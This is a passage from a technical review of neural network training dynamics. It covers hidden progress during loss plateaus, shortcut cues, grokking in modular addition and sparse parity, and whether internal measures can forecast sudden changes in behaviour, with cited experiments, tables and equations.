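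The researchers then used linear probes to look for intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition or the queue of vertices still to visit in breadth-first search. They fitted each probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new ones, using networks with random weights as a baseline. The probes could decode several of these results before the loss fell, including the carries and the queue. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features, and call those that appear during or after the drop loud features.

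A network learning binary addition can form a carry without lowering its loss. Each bit of the sum is the parity of three bits: the two input bits at that position and the carry from the previous position. Because the input bits are random, a network that has the carry but can't yet combine it with both input bits predicts the output bit no better than chance. This is a smaller version of the obstacle in sparse parity. The paper gives a similar explanation, that a network improves on these tasks only once it has all the parts and can combine them.

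To test whether the finished networks use these features, the researchers removed them from the residual stream, the vector of activity that every layer reads and adds to. If a probe reads a feature from the vector $x$ as $w^\top x + b$, the ablation replaces $x$ with

$$x^* = x - \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

which is the nearest vector at which the probe is undecided. As a control, they removed random directions, with 32 trials for each comparison. For the two arithmetic tasks, the table gives the change in accuracy relative to that control, in percentage points.

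| Task | Bits per number | Without the carry | Without the next input bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| Addition | 32 | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| Addition | 64 | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| Multiplication | 16 | −20.3 | −0.05 |

In breadth-first search on graphs with 11 vertices, removing the queue lowered performance by 43.6 points. In the maximum subarray problem with 64 numbers, removing the information on whether the previous number was negative lowered it by only 4.1. Most of these features clearly matter to the finished network, but a random direction is a lenient control because it usually overlaps little with anything the network uses.

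The paper makes two causal claims, but the ablations support only one. The abstract calls individual quiet features "causally necessary for task performance", which fits the table. The introduction also concludes that the features are "causally related to the eventual sharp drop in loss", but the addition networks had already gone through that drop before the ablations. In a 2025 version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues report that the 16-bit addition network's loss rose from below one billionth to 0.031 when they removed the carry. The ablations therefore show what the solved network depends on, but not what ended its plateau.

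The size of an ablation effect is a poor guide to when a feature formed. For 16-bit addition, the paper lists the next input bit among the loud features. With 32 bits, removing it caused a 92.7-point drop, the largest for any feature in the table. If networks learn it late at that size too, the feature whose removal did the most damage was not growing during the plateau.

The ablations also may not have removed the structure that grew earlier. At the largest budgets, probes decoded many quiet features less well than they had just before the drop, though still better than in random networks. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to a different representation.

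One could test the timing by removing the carry at every training step, starting during the plateau, and checking whether the loss falls later than usual. The network might then encode the carry in another direction, so the experimenters would have to keep refitting the probes.

### Changing attention during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025) intervened during training in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* In their main task, a small transformer receives 16 random numbers between 1 and 16. It has to output the first number unchanged, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). For an input that starts with 5, 14, 9, the correct output starts with 5, 2, 6.

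The transformer has one layer. Its attention step scores every earlier position and adds up information from those positions, weighted by the scores. The attention map is the full table of scores. To compute a sum, the network should give high scores to the two numbers being added and low scores to everything else. Each training step used 256 fresh sequences, so the network did not rely on memorisation.

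During the plateau, the network copies the first number correctly and fails on most of the rest. A network that copied the first number and guessed the other 15 would be right about 12% of the time. The wrong outputs are mostly repetitions. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs that equal the next output rises to about 0.8, compared with about 0.06 in the correct answers. The hidden activity at different output positions also becomes nearly parallel. Leaving out the first position, the average cosine similarity reaches about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

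The attention map improves gradually. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the total absolute attention score that falls on the relevant positions. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose noticeably while the loss barely decreased. To test whether this growth affects the timing of the later change, they either multiplied the scores at the relevant positions by a constant or retrained the network with some of its parts fixed at their final values from an earlier run.

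| Intervention | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Relevant scores × 10 from the start | Faster convergence; similarity peaks at about 0.6, very briefly |
| Relevant scores × 10 from step 25, 50 or 75 | Similarity drops at once, then repetition falls and the network converges |
| Relevant scores × 0.5 or 0.2 from the start | Much slower convergence, with frequent repetition throughout the plateau |
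| Final attention map fixed from the start | Much faster learning without a significant plateau |
| Final hidden units after the attention step fixed from the start | Plateau remains |
| Final embeddings and output layer fixed from the start | Plateau remains |

Fixing the attention map also meant fixing the embeddings, the vectors that represent each number and its position. But the embeddings and output layer did not help by themselves, so they cannot explain why the plateau disappeared. This result and the opposite effects of strengthening and weakening the right scores are good evidence that slow learning of the attention map causes the plateau in this task.

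There is weaker evidence that the amount of correct attention at a given step determines how much longer the plateau will last. Multiplying a score by 10 immediately gives the network more correct attention, but it also multiplies the gradient that reaches the original score, so the network may learn faster from then on. Strengthening the attention weights once and then continuing training as normal would separate the two effects.

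Repetition also declines before the loss drops, so it would work as a warning sign, but Gopalani and Hu changed it only indirectly, through the attention map. They also tried a task in which each output is the sum of all inputs so far, so neighbouring outputs in the training data are never equal. The network did not start repeating itself in adjacent positions, but it still went through a plateau, during which it used only a few different numbers. Adjacent repetition is therefore not necessary for a plateau, although a more general lack of variety might be.

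For large language models, the evidence is only observational. In the Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between hidden states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 early in training. In OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not manipulate attention in these models, so the same symptoms could have a different cause.

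The plateau in the number task also differs from a shortcut plateau, where the core feature has to outweigh the cue on minority examples. Copying the first number is part of the correct solution, so the network never has to unlearn it, and better attention doesn't have to outweigh it. Other tasks in the paper work similarly. In multi-digit addition, for example, the network first learns the leading digit of the result, which is the final carry.

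### When fixing one part is not enough

An induction head is a circuit in a transformer that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them. It needs a component that attends from each token to the one before it, and researchers often use this previous-token attention as a progress measure for the whole circuit. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) held this attention pattern fixed during training, so the network didn't have to learn it. The loss still dropped suddenly, with a similar profile. The paper concludes that the remaining steps contain interacting parts, and identifies three main parts of the circuit overall.

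The disjoint-PolyNet of Barak and colleagues shows why this can happen. With three blocks, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. All three weights start at 1. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs per block, accuracy reaches 51% when they are about 11. One can calculate what happens if some of them are fixed at 11 from the start.

| Relevant weights fixed at 11 | How the others grow | Time until they reach 11 |
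|---|---|---|
| None | Faster than exponentially | 0.91 |
| One | Exponentially | 0.22 |
| Two | At constant speed | 0.08 |

Fixing one weight shortens the plateau by about three quarters, but accuracy still stays flat and then rises quickly because the other two weights still speed up each other's growth. The fixed weight is a cause of the jump, even though the jump still happens without that weight's growth. An experiment of this kind therefore has to compare the timing of the curve as well as its shape. If there is still a sudden drop with a similar shape, previous-token attention is not the only slow part, but it may still have contributed to the delay.

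### A plateau held by frequency counting

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) reports the closest transformer experiment to a shortcut plateau. Each training sequence comes from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer must predict the next state from the sequence so far, without being given the chain's transition probabilities.

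Suppose the sequence is 1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2. Frequency counting is a simple strategy that uses how often each state has occurred. State 1 makes up nine of the 15 entries, so frequency counting gives it a probability of about 60%. Pair counting is better suited to a Markov chain because it uses only what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The current state is 2, and the two earlier 2s were followed by a 0 and a 1, so pair counting gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

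The network first predicts all states with equal probability, then quickly adopts frequency counting and stays with it for a long time. The loss then drops again as the network forms an induction head and switches to pair counting. Edelman and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how far the network's predictions were from those of each strategy. Shortly before the second drop, the first layer also began to favour some distances between tokens over others in an alternating pattern, a sign that the circuit was forming. All ten runs with different random seeds went through the same phases, although the timing varied.

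To find out whether frequency counting helps or hinders the network, the researchers made counting useless by training networks only on chains that visit every state equally often in the long run. With two states, for example, a chain might stay in its current state 90% of the time and switch 10% of the time. Each state then makes up about half of a long sequence, so their frequencies are little help in predicting the next state, but the current state predicts it well. Networks trained on such chains had only one sudden drop, without the intermediate plateau. They also learned much faster, even when tested on the original mix of chains.

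This comparison alone does not show that frequency counting caused the delay, because the new chains might be better training material for pair counting. Edelman and colleagues ran a further experiment with four states that addresses this objection. They gave two groups of networks the same sequences from the balanced chains. A quarter of one group's data was extra sequences from chains whose next state does not depend on the current one, so frequency counting was optimal on them. Over ten random seeds, the networks with the extra data needed more of the shared sequences to form an induction head, although they eventually reached a somewhat lower loss.

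Dilution probably doesn't explain the delay. Only about three quarters of each mixed batch came from the balanced chains, but if batch sizes were equal, the networks trained on these batches also took about a third more steps to get through the same balanced sequences, so the two effects roughly cancel. More plausibly, the usefulness of the simple strategy delayed learning of the better one, as a cue delays learning of a core feature.

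The two settings are similar but differ in two ways, so the slowdown factor $4q(1-q)$ does not carry over to this task. On a balanced chain, frequency counting gives no useful information, whereas a cue points to the wrong answer on every minority example. Frequency counting and pair counting also use the same two attention layers, while Qiu and colleagues found that the cue and the core feature mostly occupied separate neurons.

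The experiment also doesn't intervene on the growth of the induction head. It changes the data to make the easy solution more or less useful, which shows that the easy solution affects when the plateau ends, but not that a partly formed induction head makes it end sooner.

The paper's theory comes closer to supporting that claim. For a simplified transformer that starts with all its adjustable weights at zero, Edelman and colleagues prove that the first gradient step changes only the second layer, which becomes a mixture of the pattern needed for pair counting and the uniform pattern that corresponds to frequency counting. The gradient on the first layer is exactly zero until the second layer starts to favour matching states, and then it favours looking back one token. In this model, growth in the second layer is therefore a cause of growth in the first.

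However, the proof covers only two gradient steps, with chosen learning rates, and averages over all possible sequences, so it does not predict how long a plateau lasts in ordinary training. It also does not explain why the extra sequences cause a delay. In the mixed setting, the first step, which prepares the second layer, gets nearly all of its gradient from sequences on which frequency counting is optimal.

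### The missing experiment on a shortcut plateau

None of these papers altered the growth of a core feature while a spurious cue kept accuracy flat. For sparse parity without a cue, Barak and colleagues proved that a frozen hidden layer is not enough, so some growth is necessary. But this does not show that the amount of growth at a given moment determines when accuracy rises. Refitting the last layer does not show this either, because it changes how the network's answers use the core neurons without changing the growth of those neurons.

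The running example would allow a direct test. One would train the network with the four-bit cue and the ten-bit core feature at $q = 0.9$ and save a copy during the plateau, once the decoded core correlation has risen but minority accuracy is still near zero. Training would then continue from several versions of that copy, all with the same batches:

- an unaltered version
- one with the weights on the core bits reset to their starting values
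- one in which those weights have moved twice as far from their starting values
- one with the core neurons' incoming weights taken from the finished run and held fixed
- a control with equally large changes to the weights on noise bits.

The outcome to compare is the step at which minority accuracy starts to rise. If the loss stays the same immediately after an intervention, the intervention has altered only structure that did not yet affect the output. If the loss changes, either the core feature was already contributing or the intervention has disturbed the cue.

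The simplified neuron that LaBonte and Muthukumar used for XOR gives a rough estimate of the size of these effects. With a minority share of 0.1, its core weight grows at a rate of 0.395, so doubling that weight should make the minority predictions flip $\log 2/0.395$, or about 1.8, time units earlier, which is 35 steps at their learning rate. Resetting the weight halfway to the flip should delay it by about 6.3 time units, or 126 steps. These numbers are for a two-bit core feature and a one-bit cue. Only the direction of the effects should carry over to a ten-bit parity, which may not grow exponentially from the start.

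If resetting the core weights made little difference, some other process would have to set the timing of the later change. That process may be the shrinking of the cue weights, which LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest as an explanation for their simulations. One could test this by fixing the cue weights at their plateau values while the core feature keeps training. If the minority predictions still flipped at about the usual time, the shrinking of the cue weights would not be what sets the timing.

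## Is this the same thing as grokking?

Grokking and a shortcut plateau look alike if you only track the network's scores. In both, the network first learns a solution that works for only some examples, its score on the others stays flat for a long time, and then that score rises quickly. Researchers have also found the better solution forming inside the network before the rise in both cases. However, a network that groks usually fits its whole training set before the rise. By then, it has almost none of the training errors that would keep strengthening a core feature while the network relies on a cue, so something else must cause the switch to the better solution.

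### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained each network on part of the table of an operation, such as division modulo 97, and tested it on the missing entries. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the structure of the numbers from the table. In the run that took nearly a million steps to generalise, the network trained on half of the table. Its loss on the missing entries rose until about step 100,000 before falling, so at first the network seemed to be moving away from the solution.

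The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. For one operation, combining permutations of five objects, the networks needed about 25–30% of the table. In that range, one percentage point less data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, the training and held-out curves stayed closer together.

Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other training methods they tried. However, they used no weight decay in the run with the million-step delay, to show how late generalisation can begin. Any theory that explains grokking by weight decay alone has to account for that run.

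### The algorithm inside a network that groks

Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used the whole training set, with weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but held-out accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

The finished network adds numbers by adding angles. This works because a full turn leads back to the start, as on a clock, and 113 likewise counts as 0. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the steps are as follows.

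1. The embedding layer places each number on a circle, as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency.
2. The attention layer and the hidden units combine the two positions into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. They use the standard rules for adding angles. The cosine of a sum, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
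3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.
4. The network adds up these values over several frequencies. In the main run it used five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.59, because the waves all peak at the correct sum and partly cancel elsewhere.

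Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the components at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. When they instead removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

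### Restricted and excluded loss

Both of their progress measures apply this kind of removal to copies of the network saved during training. They run each saved copy on all 12,769 pairs and write its outputs as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. For the restricted loss, they keep only the constant and the waves for $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, then compute the loss. This shows how well the network would do using only the new algorithm. For the excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and compute the loss on the training examples. This shows how well the network could still fit those examples without the new algorithm.

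| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rise in excluded loss during circuit formation is the clearest sign of hidden change. The network's training score stays the same while the network relies less and less on memorised examples. The sum of the squared weights also falls during this phase, and falls faster during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. This removal makes the held-out loss drop, although the new algorithm is already in place by then.

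*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar sequence in two-layer networks. It also divides grokking into three stages and finds that weight decay prunes frequencies that are not part of the solution.

Nanda and colleagues found that limited data creates the gap between training and test loss but does not cause the sudden improvement. A network that learned to add five-digit numbers from fresh examples showed no such gap, yet its loss still dropped suddenly several times as it learned the digits of the answer one after another. When they restricted training to 700 examples, the network grokked. A network trained to predict repeated sequences also improved suddenly on fresh data, and grokked when it had only 512 examples.

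### Sparse parity with a fixed training set

Barak and colleagues found the same thing for sparse parity without a cue. With fresh examples, training and test accuracy both stay near 50% and then rise together. They also trained networks with 100 hidden units on fixed training sets of different sizes, in batches of 32. With large sets, there was almost no gap between training and test error. With very small sets, training failed. With intermediate sizes, the networks first fitted their training examples and learned the parity only much later.

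Weight decay widened the range of set sizes at which the networks eventually generalised, but too much of it stopped them from learning. It can matter so much because these runs used the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,h(x))$, which is exactly zero once every training example has a margin of at least 1. The gradient is then zero too, so the network stops changing if nothing else acts on the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights until some margins fall below 1 again, and those examples produce a new gradient.

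The same task can produce a plateau with or without grokking. In both cases, the weights on the relevant bits have to outgrow those on the irrelevant bits, but with a small fixed training set the network can fit the labels before this happens.

### Comparing the plateaus

The comparison below uses the running example at $q = 0.9$ with fresh data, and modular addition as Nanda and colleagues trained it.

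| | Shortcut plateau | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Early solution | The cue | Memorised examples |
| Training accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Training loss | About 0.325 nats | Below one millionth |
| Training data | Fresh at every step | About 3,830 fixed pairs |
| Where the network fails | Minority examples, in training and test data alike | Held-out examples only |
| What moves it on | Errors that the cue leaves | Weight decay |
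| What happens to the early solution | Much of it can remain | Weight decay removes it |

The difference in training loss matters most. On the shortcut plateau, the network assigns an average probability of $2q(1-q) = 0.18$ to wrong answers, which already includes the slowdown by $4q(1-q)$. When the loss is very small, this average error is about equal to the loss, so in modular addition it is below one millionth. The gradient from training errors is then at least 180,000 times weaker than on the shortcut plateau. The optimiser, AdamW, partly compensates by scaling up small gradients. But when Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or any other regularisation, the network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the new algorithm never formed.

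The two cases also differ in what happens to the early solution. In the running example, the analogue of restricted loss keeps only the core feature's contribution, and the analogue of excluded loss keeps only the cue's. If the cue margin always takes its best value, the restricted loss falls from 0.693 to 0.217 by the time the minority predictions flip. The excluded loss rises only from 0.325 to 0.359, and it would never exceed 0.398, because the best cue margin never falls below half its original value. A measure of how far the network has abandoned its early solution would therefore barely change during a shortcut plateau.

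### Competition between circuits

Several theories would nevertheless attribute both phenomena to one mechanism. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, credit Varma and colleagues, among others, with explaining grokking by competition between circuits that differ in efficiency. Nanda and colleagues similarly speculate that the memorised solution has to grow with the number of training examples, while the general one stays the same size. With enough examples, the general solution would therefore need smaller weights to fit them.

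Because of this difference, weight decay can slowly shift the network from one circuit to the other. It shrinks both circuits at every step, which slightly lowers the network's confidence, and training then restores that confidence. The circuit that produces more output for the same amount of weight recovers more easily, so its share grows while the training score stays the same.

The effect of dataset size mostly fits. For addition modulo 113, networks trained on 30–50% of the pairs grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised at once. Those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, where 30% of the pairs is only about 840 examples, networks did not generalise with the usual weight decay but did with five times as much. But the number of examples does not explain everything. For addition modulo 401, 5% of the pairs is about 8,000 examples,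 twice as many as in the main experiment, yet those networks never generalised.

In the running example, the cue is probably the more efficient circuit, so this explanation does not carry over with the cue as the inefficient one. The construction that computes a ten-bit parity with eleven hidden units needs 110 weights on core bits, while the corresponding construction for a four-bit cue needs five units and 20 weights. At the same margin, weight decay should therefore favour the cue. The network comes to rely on the core feature because that feature predicts the label correctly more often, and the simplified neuron that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed stops relying on the cue without any weight decay.

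### From lazy to rich training

In 2023, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed a second theory, that a network groks when it first fits its training set through lazy training and shifts to rich training only later. In lazy training, a network keeps roughly its starting features and fits the data by adjusting how it combines them, while in rich training it changes the features themselves. Chou and colleagues report that the original analysis covered two-layer networks trained on polynomial regression, and that the delay before the network generalized depended on how strongly its output was scaled and how well its starting features suited the task.

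A shortcut plateau could work this way if the starting features already contained the cue. That would be true of a single input bit, as in the XOR experiments, but not of the four-bit cue. There are 4,845 four-bit parities of 20 inputs, so a linear readout of 100 random hidden units can explain, on average, at most about 2% of the variance of one of them. The network must therefore change its hidden units to learn the cue, which means feature learning has already begun when the plateau starts. During the plateau, the network learns a second feature.

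Chou and colleagues tested the lazy-to-rich theory on grokking itself. They divided a network into an encoder (everything up to the last hidden layer) and a readout (the final linear layer), and measured each separately throughout training. The measures require the labels and the hidden activity but no knowledge of the algorithm, so they work for modular addition, permutations and sparse parity.

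For the encoder, they use the critical dimension. The hidden activity is projected onto random directions, and the critical dimension is the smallest number of directions that lets a linear classifier still separate the labels at least half the time. A lower value means that the encoder separates the labels more cleanly. The critical dimension fell gradually, whereas it should have stayed level until grokking started if features began to change only then. Depending on the task and network, 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before held-out accuracy began to rise.

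For the readout, Chou and colleagues measure how well the similarity between two examples' hidden activity matches whether the examples share a label. This match determines how effectively the last layer can learn. After the network had fitted its training set, the match was much better on training examples than on test examples, and the difference shrank as the network grokked. The difference was much smaller in comparable networks that generalised without delay. They conclude that the encoder improves slowly throughout training, while the readout adapts quickly to the training data.

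This is evidence against a sudden switch from lazy to rich training, but a gradual change would fit both accounts. The low end of the range, 5% of the fall on test data, is also weak evidence of early progress. The measurements are observational, so they don't show that the encoder's gradual improvement determines when the network groks.

The same division describes a shortcut plateau well, since refitting the last layer on balanced data reveals a core feature that the original readout barely uses. But during a shortcut plateau, the readout favours the majority group rather than the training set. If the model trains on fresh data, training and test examples come from the same source, so the difference that Chou and colleagues measure would be about zero throughout the plateau.

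### The norm-hierarchy theory

The most explicit attempt to cover grokking and shortcuts together comes from Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They assume that two solutions fit the training data, that the shortcut has the larger weights and that the network reaches it first. Weight decay then shrinks the squared size of the weights, $V$, by a constant factor per step. The time it takes to get from the shortcut's size to that of the better solution is

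$$T \propto \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{better}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Halving the weight decay should double the delay.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured border that matched the class in 95% of the training images. The delay did not follow the law. They report a correlation of −0.43 and state that the predicted scaling fails. The accuracies on photographs without a border are also a problem.

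| Weight decay | Change in weight size after its peak | Accuracy without the border |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Falls by less than 1% | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The theory predicts that networks keep the shortcut when weight decay is weak and leave it when weight decay is intermediate. But without the border, networks with weak weight decay did at least as well as those with intermediate weight decay. This contradicts one of the paper's captions, which says that accuracy peaks in the intermediate range. A larger network, ResNet18, did do best at an intermediate value. Its accuracy was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% as weight decay rose from 0.01 to 1. On Waterbirds, weight decay did not clearly affect accuracy on the worst group, and on CelebA the least weight decay gave the best result.

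Truong and Truong explain the failures by saying that the law holds only when the two solutions differ cleanly in the size of their weights. They report that modular arithmetic meets this condition and follows the law closely, but leave the full evidence to another paper. CIFAR-10 does not follow the law, even though it has an intermediate score on the condition.

The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has larger weights. It defines the shortcut as having the larger weights, but gives it the smaller weights when explaining why the network finds it first, and again when discussing language models. The argument requires the shortcut to have the larger weights. If it has the smaller weights, the logarithm in the delay law is negative and weight decay pushes the network towards the shortcut.

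Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation, that the pressure to leave the shortcut comes mostly from minority examples, not weight decay. As the agreement rate $q$ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.95 and 1, accuracy without the border fell from 78.2% to 74.8%, 58.5% and 10.2% (chance level for ten classes). The theorem assumes that both solutions fit the training data perfectly. The border can do this by itself only when $q = 1$, and there the networks never left the shortcut within 200 epochs.

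### Grokking without a new feature

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. This also weakens the link between grokking and hidden features, because linear regression only weights its inputs and has no hidden units in which a feature could form. They also induced grokking on algorithmic tasks by adding input dimensions with spurious information.

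That result somewhat resembles shortcut learning. If there are enough uninformative inputs, they can match a limited set of training labels by chance. They then act like a cue that works on the training set but fails on all other data.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model in which one can follow this exactly. Each example has one core input, equal to the label times a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ inputs of pure noise. The model's output is

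$$h(x) = g\,y + z^\top w, \qquad g = \varepsilon u v,$$

where $z$ contains the noise inputs, $w$ their weights, and $u$ and $v$ are two weights that multiply the core input. With $n$ training examples and fewer noise inputs than examples, the noise weights can fit only part of the labels. The share they cannot fit, $r$, is about $1 - d/n$. Once the noise weights have settled, and without weight decay, the core contribution follows

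$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 2\varepsilon r\,g(1-g).$$

Growth is slow because $\varepsilon$ is small, and it also depends on the errors that the noise inputs leave. In one of their experiments, with 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, $r$ is about 0.1. Their formula for test accuracy then gives approximately these values.

| Core contribution $g$ | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 50% |
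| 0.25 | 0.028 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 99.9% |

Training accuracy is about 99.9% or higher in every row. Test accuracy is only 63% when the model is already halfway to the correct core contribution, because the noise weights still disturb its answers on new examples. The noise weights disturb the answers more when there are almost as many noise inputs as examples, and good test accuracy can then come well after the model has learned the core contribution.

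The core input is available from the start here, so the model only has to give it more weight and no feature forms. Replacing $uv$ with a single weight makes the model fully linear. The growth rate becomes $\varepsilon^2 r(1-g)$, and a small $\varepsilon$ still delays generalisation. Late generalisation therefore does not prove that a network was building anything new beforehand.

The pressure to learn the core feature comes from a source more like that in a shortcut plateau than that in modular addition. Training accuracy is almost perfect, but the squared loss is still about a tenth of its initial value, and the remaining errors drive the core contribution. If there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise inputs can fit every label, so $r$ drops to zero and the core contribution stops growing. A cue that is never wrong holds back the core feature in much the same way.

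### Does the size of the weights explain the delay?

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking by the size of the network's weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss typically looks like an L, because the network can fit the training set at any size above a threshold. Test loss looks like a U, so the network generalises only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights fits its training set almost immediately, but its weights then take a long time to shrink into that range. Using this picture, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

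This explains why larger starting weights or weaker weight decay can lengthen the delay. It is less convincing as an account of all grokking. Besides the run by Power and colleagues without weight decay, Gning and Dohmatob's model groks without it, and strong weight decay prevents the model from generalising. In their model, the final core contribution is

$$g_\infty = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon r}\right).$$

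With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, a weight decay of 0.001 is enough to reduce the core contribution to zero. A weak signal requires large weights, so weight decay removes this contribution instead of favouring it.

Other forms of regularisation can also replace weight decay. Nanda and colleagues got grokking with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training and does not shrink the weights directly. They also discuss Thilak and colleagues' proposal that repeated optimiser instabilities can take the place of regularisation when there is no weight decay. Many of Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without such instabilities, so they are not necessary when another form of regularisation is present.

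Shrinking weights don't guarantee better features either. In the coloured-border experiments, Truong and Truong compared two versions of ResNet18 that differed only in how they normalised internal activity. The squared size of the weights fell from its peak by 66% in the first version and 67% in the second, but accuracy without the border was 78.1% in the first and 50.5% in the second.

Chou and colleagues re-examined one of the image examples from *Omnigrok*, in which a network learns handwritten digits from only 1,000 images after its starting weights have been multiplied by more than four. They fitted a new readout at different times and found that its accuracy fell before the late improvement while the critical dimension rose, so the hidden units were getting worse during the delay. The final test accuracy was about 80%, which is low for handwritten digits, and the delay disappeared with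 ordinary starting weights and the full training set. In this case at least, changing the size of the weights produced a grokking-shaped curve without hidden progress.

### When a shortcut plateau turns into grokking

In both grokking and shortcut plateaus, a fast solution competes with a slow one, and the usual scores track the fast one. The eventual change does not have a single cause common to both, and either phenomenon can occur without the other. For example, hidden progress on sparse parity occurs with fresh data, where grokking is impossible, and grokking can occur in linear regression without any feature being learned.

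Grokking and hidden progress behind a shortcut can occur together when a network can use a cue and trains on a fixed set of examples. Once the network has memorised the exceptions to the cue, as Qiu and colleagues' networks probably did with 20,000 examples at $q = 0.99$, further growth of the core feature depends on weight decay or the small errors that remain. This is grokking in which the early solution combines the cue with memorised exceptions.

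The argument from efficiency suggests that a cue should make this kind of grokking harder to reach. Without the cue, the network would have to memorise all 20,000 examples, which favours the general solution, but with it the network only has to memorise the 200 exceptions that the cue gets wrong. If the resources needed for memorising are proportional to the number of exceptions, the network would need about 100 times as much data before the core feature became the more efficient solution, and somewhat more after including the resources needed for the cue itself.

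Switching off weight decay in the middle of the plateau could tell the cases apart. With fresh data and $q = 0.9$, the core feature should keep growing, because the examples the cue gets wrong still drive its growth. With a fixed training set, growth should slow sharply or stop once the network has memorised the exceptions.

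## Can internal measures forecast when behaviour will change?

In small grokking experiments, internal measures have predicted changes in behaviour thousands of steps ahead, even in runs that researchers had not used to build the forecast. The predictions became much less reliable when training conditions changed, or when a network developed the right structure but never used it. None of these experiments included a spurious cue, so the case for forecasting the end of a shortcut plateau is based on theory and on what has worked for grokking.

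### What a forecast has to specify

A measure that rises before accuracy does counts as a forecast only if researchers choose the measure and the alarm threshold before seeing how the run ends. The forecast's usefulness then depends on its lead time and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without a later change that still set off the alarm. It must also do better than simpler forecasts, such as extrapolating the loss or the accuracy on the minority group.

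False alarms matter most when few runs change. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on a task called parity matching, and only 177 reached at least 95% accuracy on test examples by the end of training. If an alarm went off in 80% of those 177 runs and 20% of the other 823, it would be correct in 142 runs and false in 165.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Barez and colleagues describe work by Biderman and colleagues on forecasting whether a language model will memorise a particular training text. If the forecast misses a case, developers train a full model that leaks the text, whereas a false alarm only wastes a trial run that takes little compute. Biderman and colleagues therefore argue for catching as many cases as possible.

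Another simple forecast is that a new run will acquire capabilities at about the same stages as earlier runs. According to Barez and colleagues, language models trained from different random seeds generally do this, although some runs differ substantially. An internal measure has to predict changes more accurately than this forecast does.

### Measures built with hindsight

Researchers usually build a progress measure only after training. Nanda and colleagues, for example, examined the finished network to find the five key frequencies for their restricted loss. Partway through training, nobody would have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to keep.

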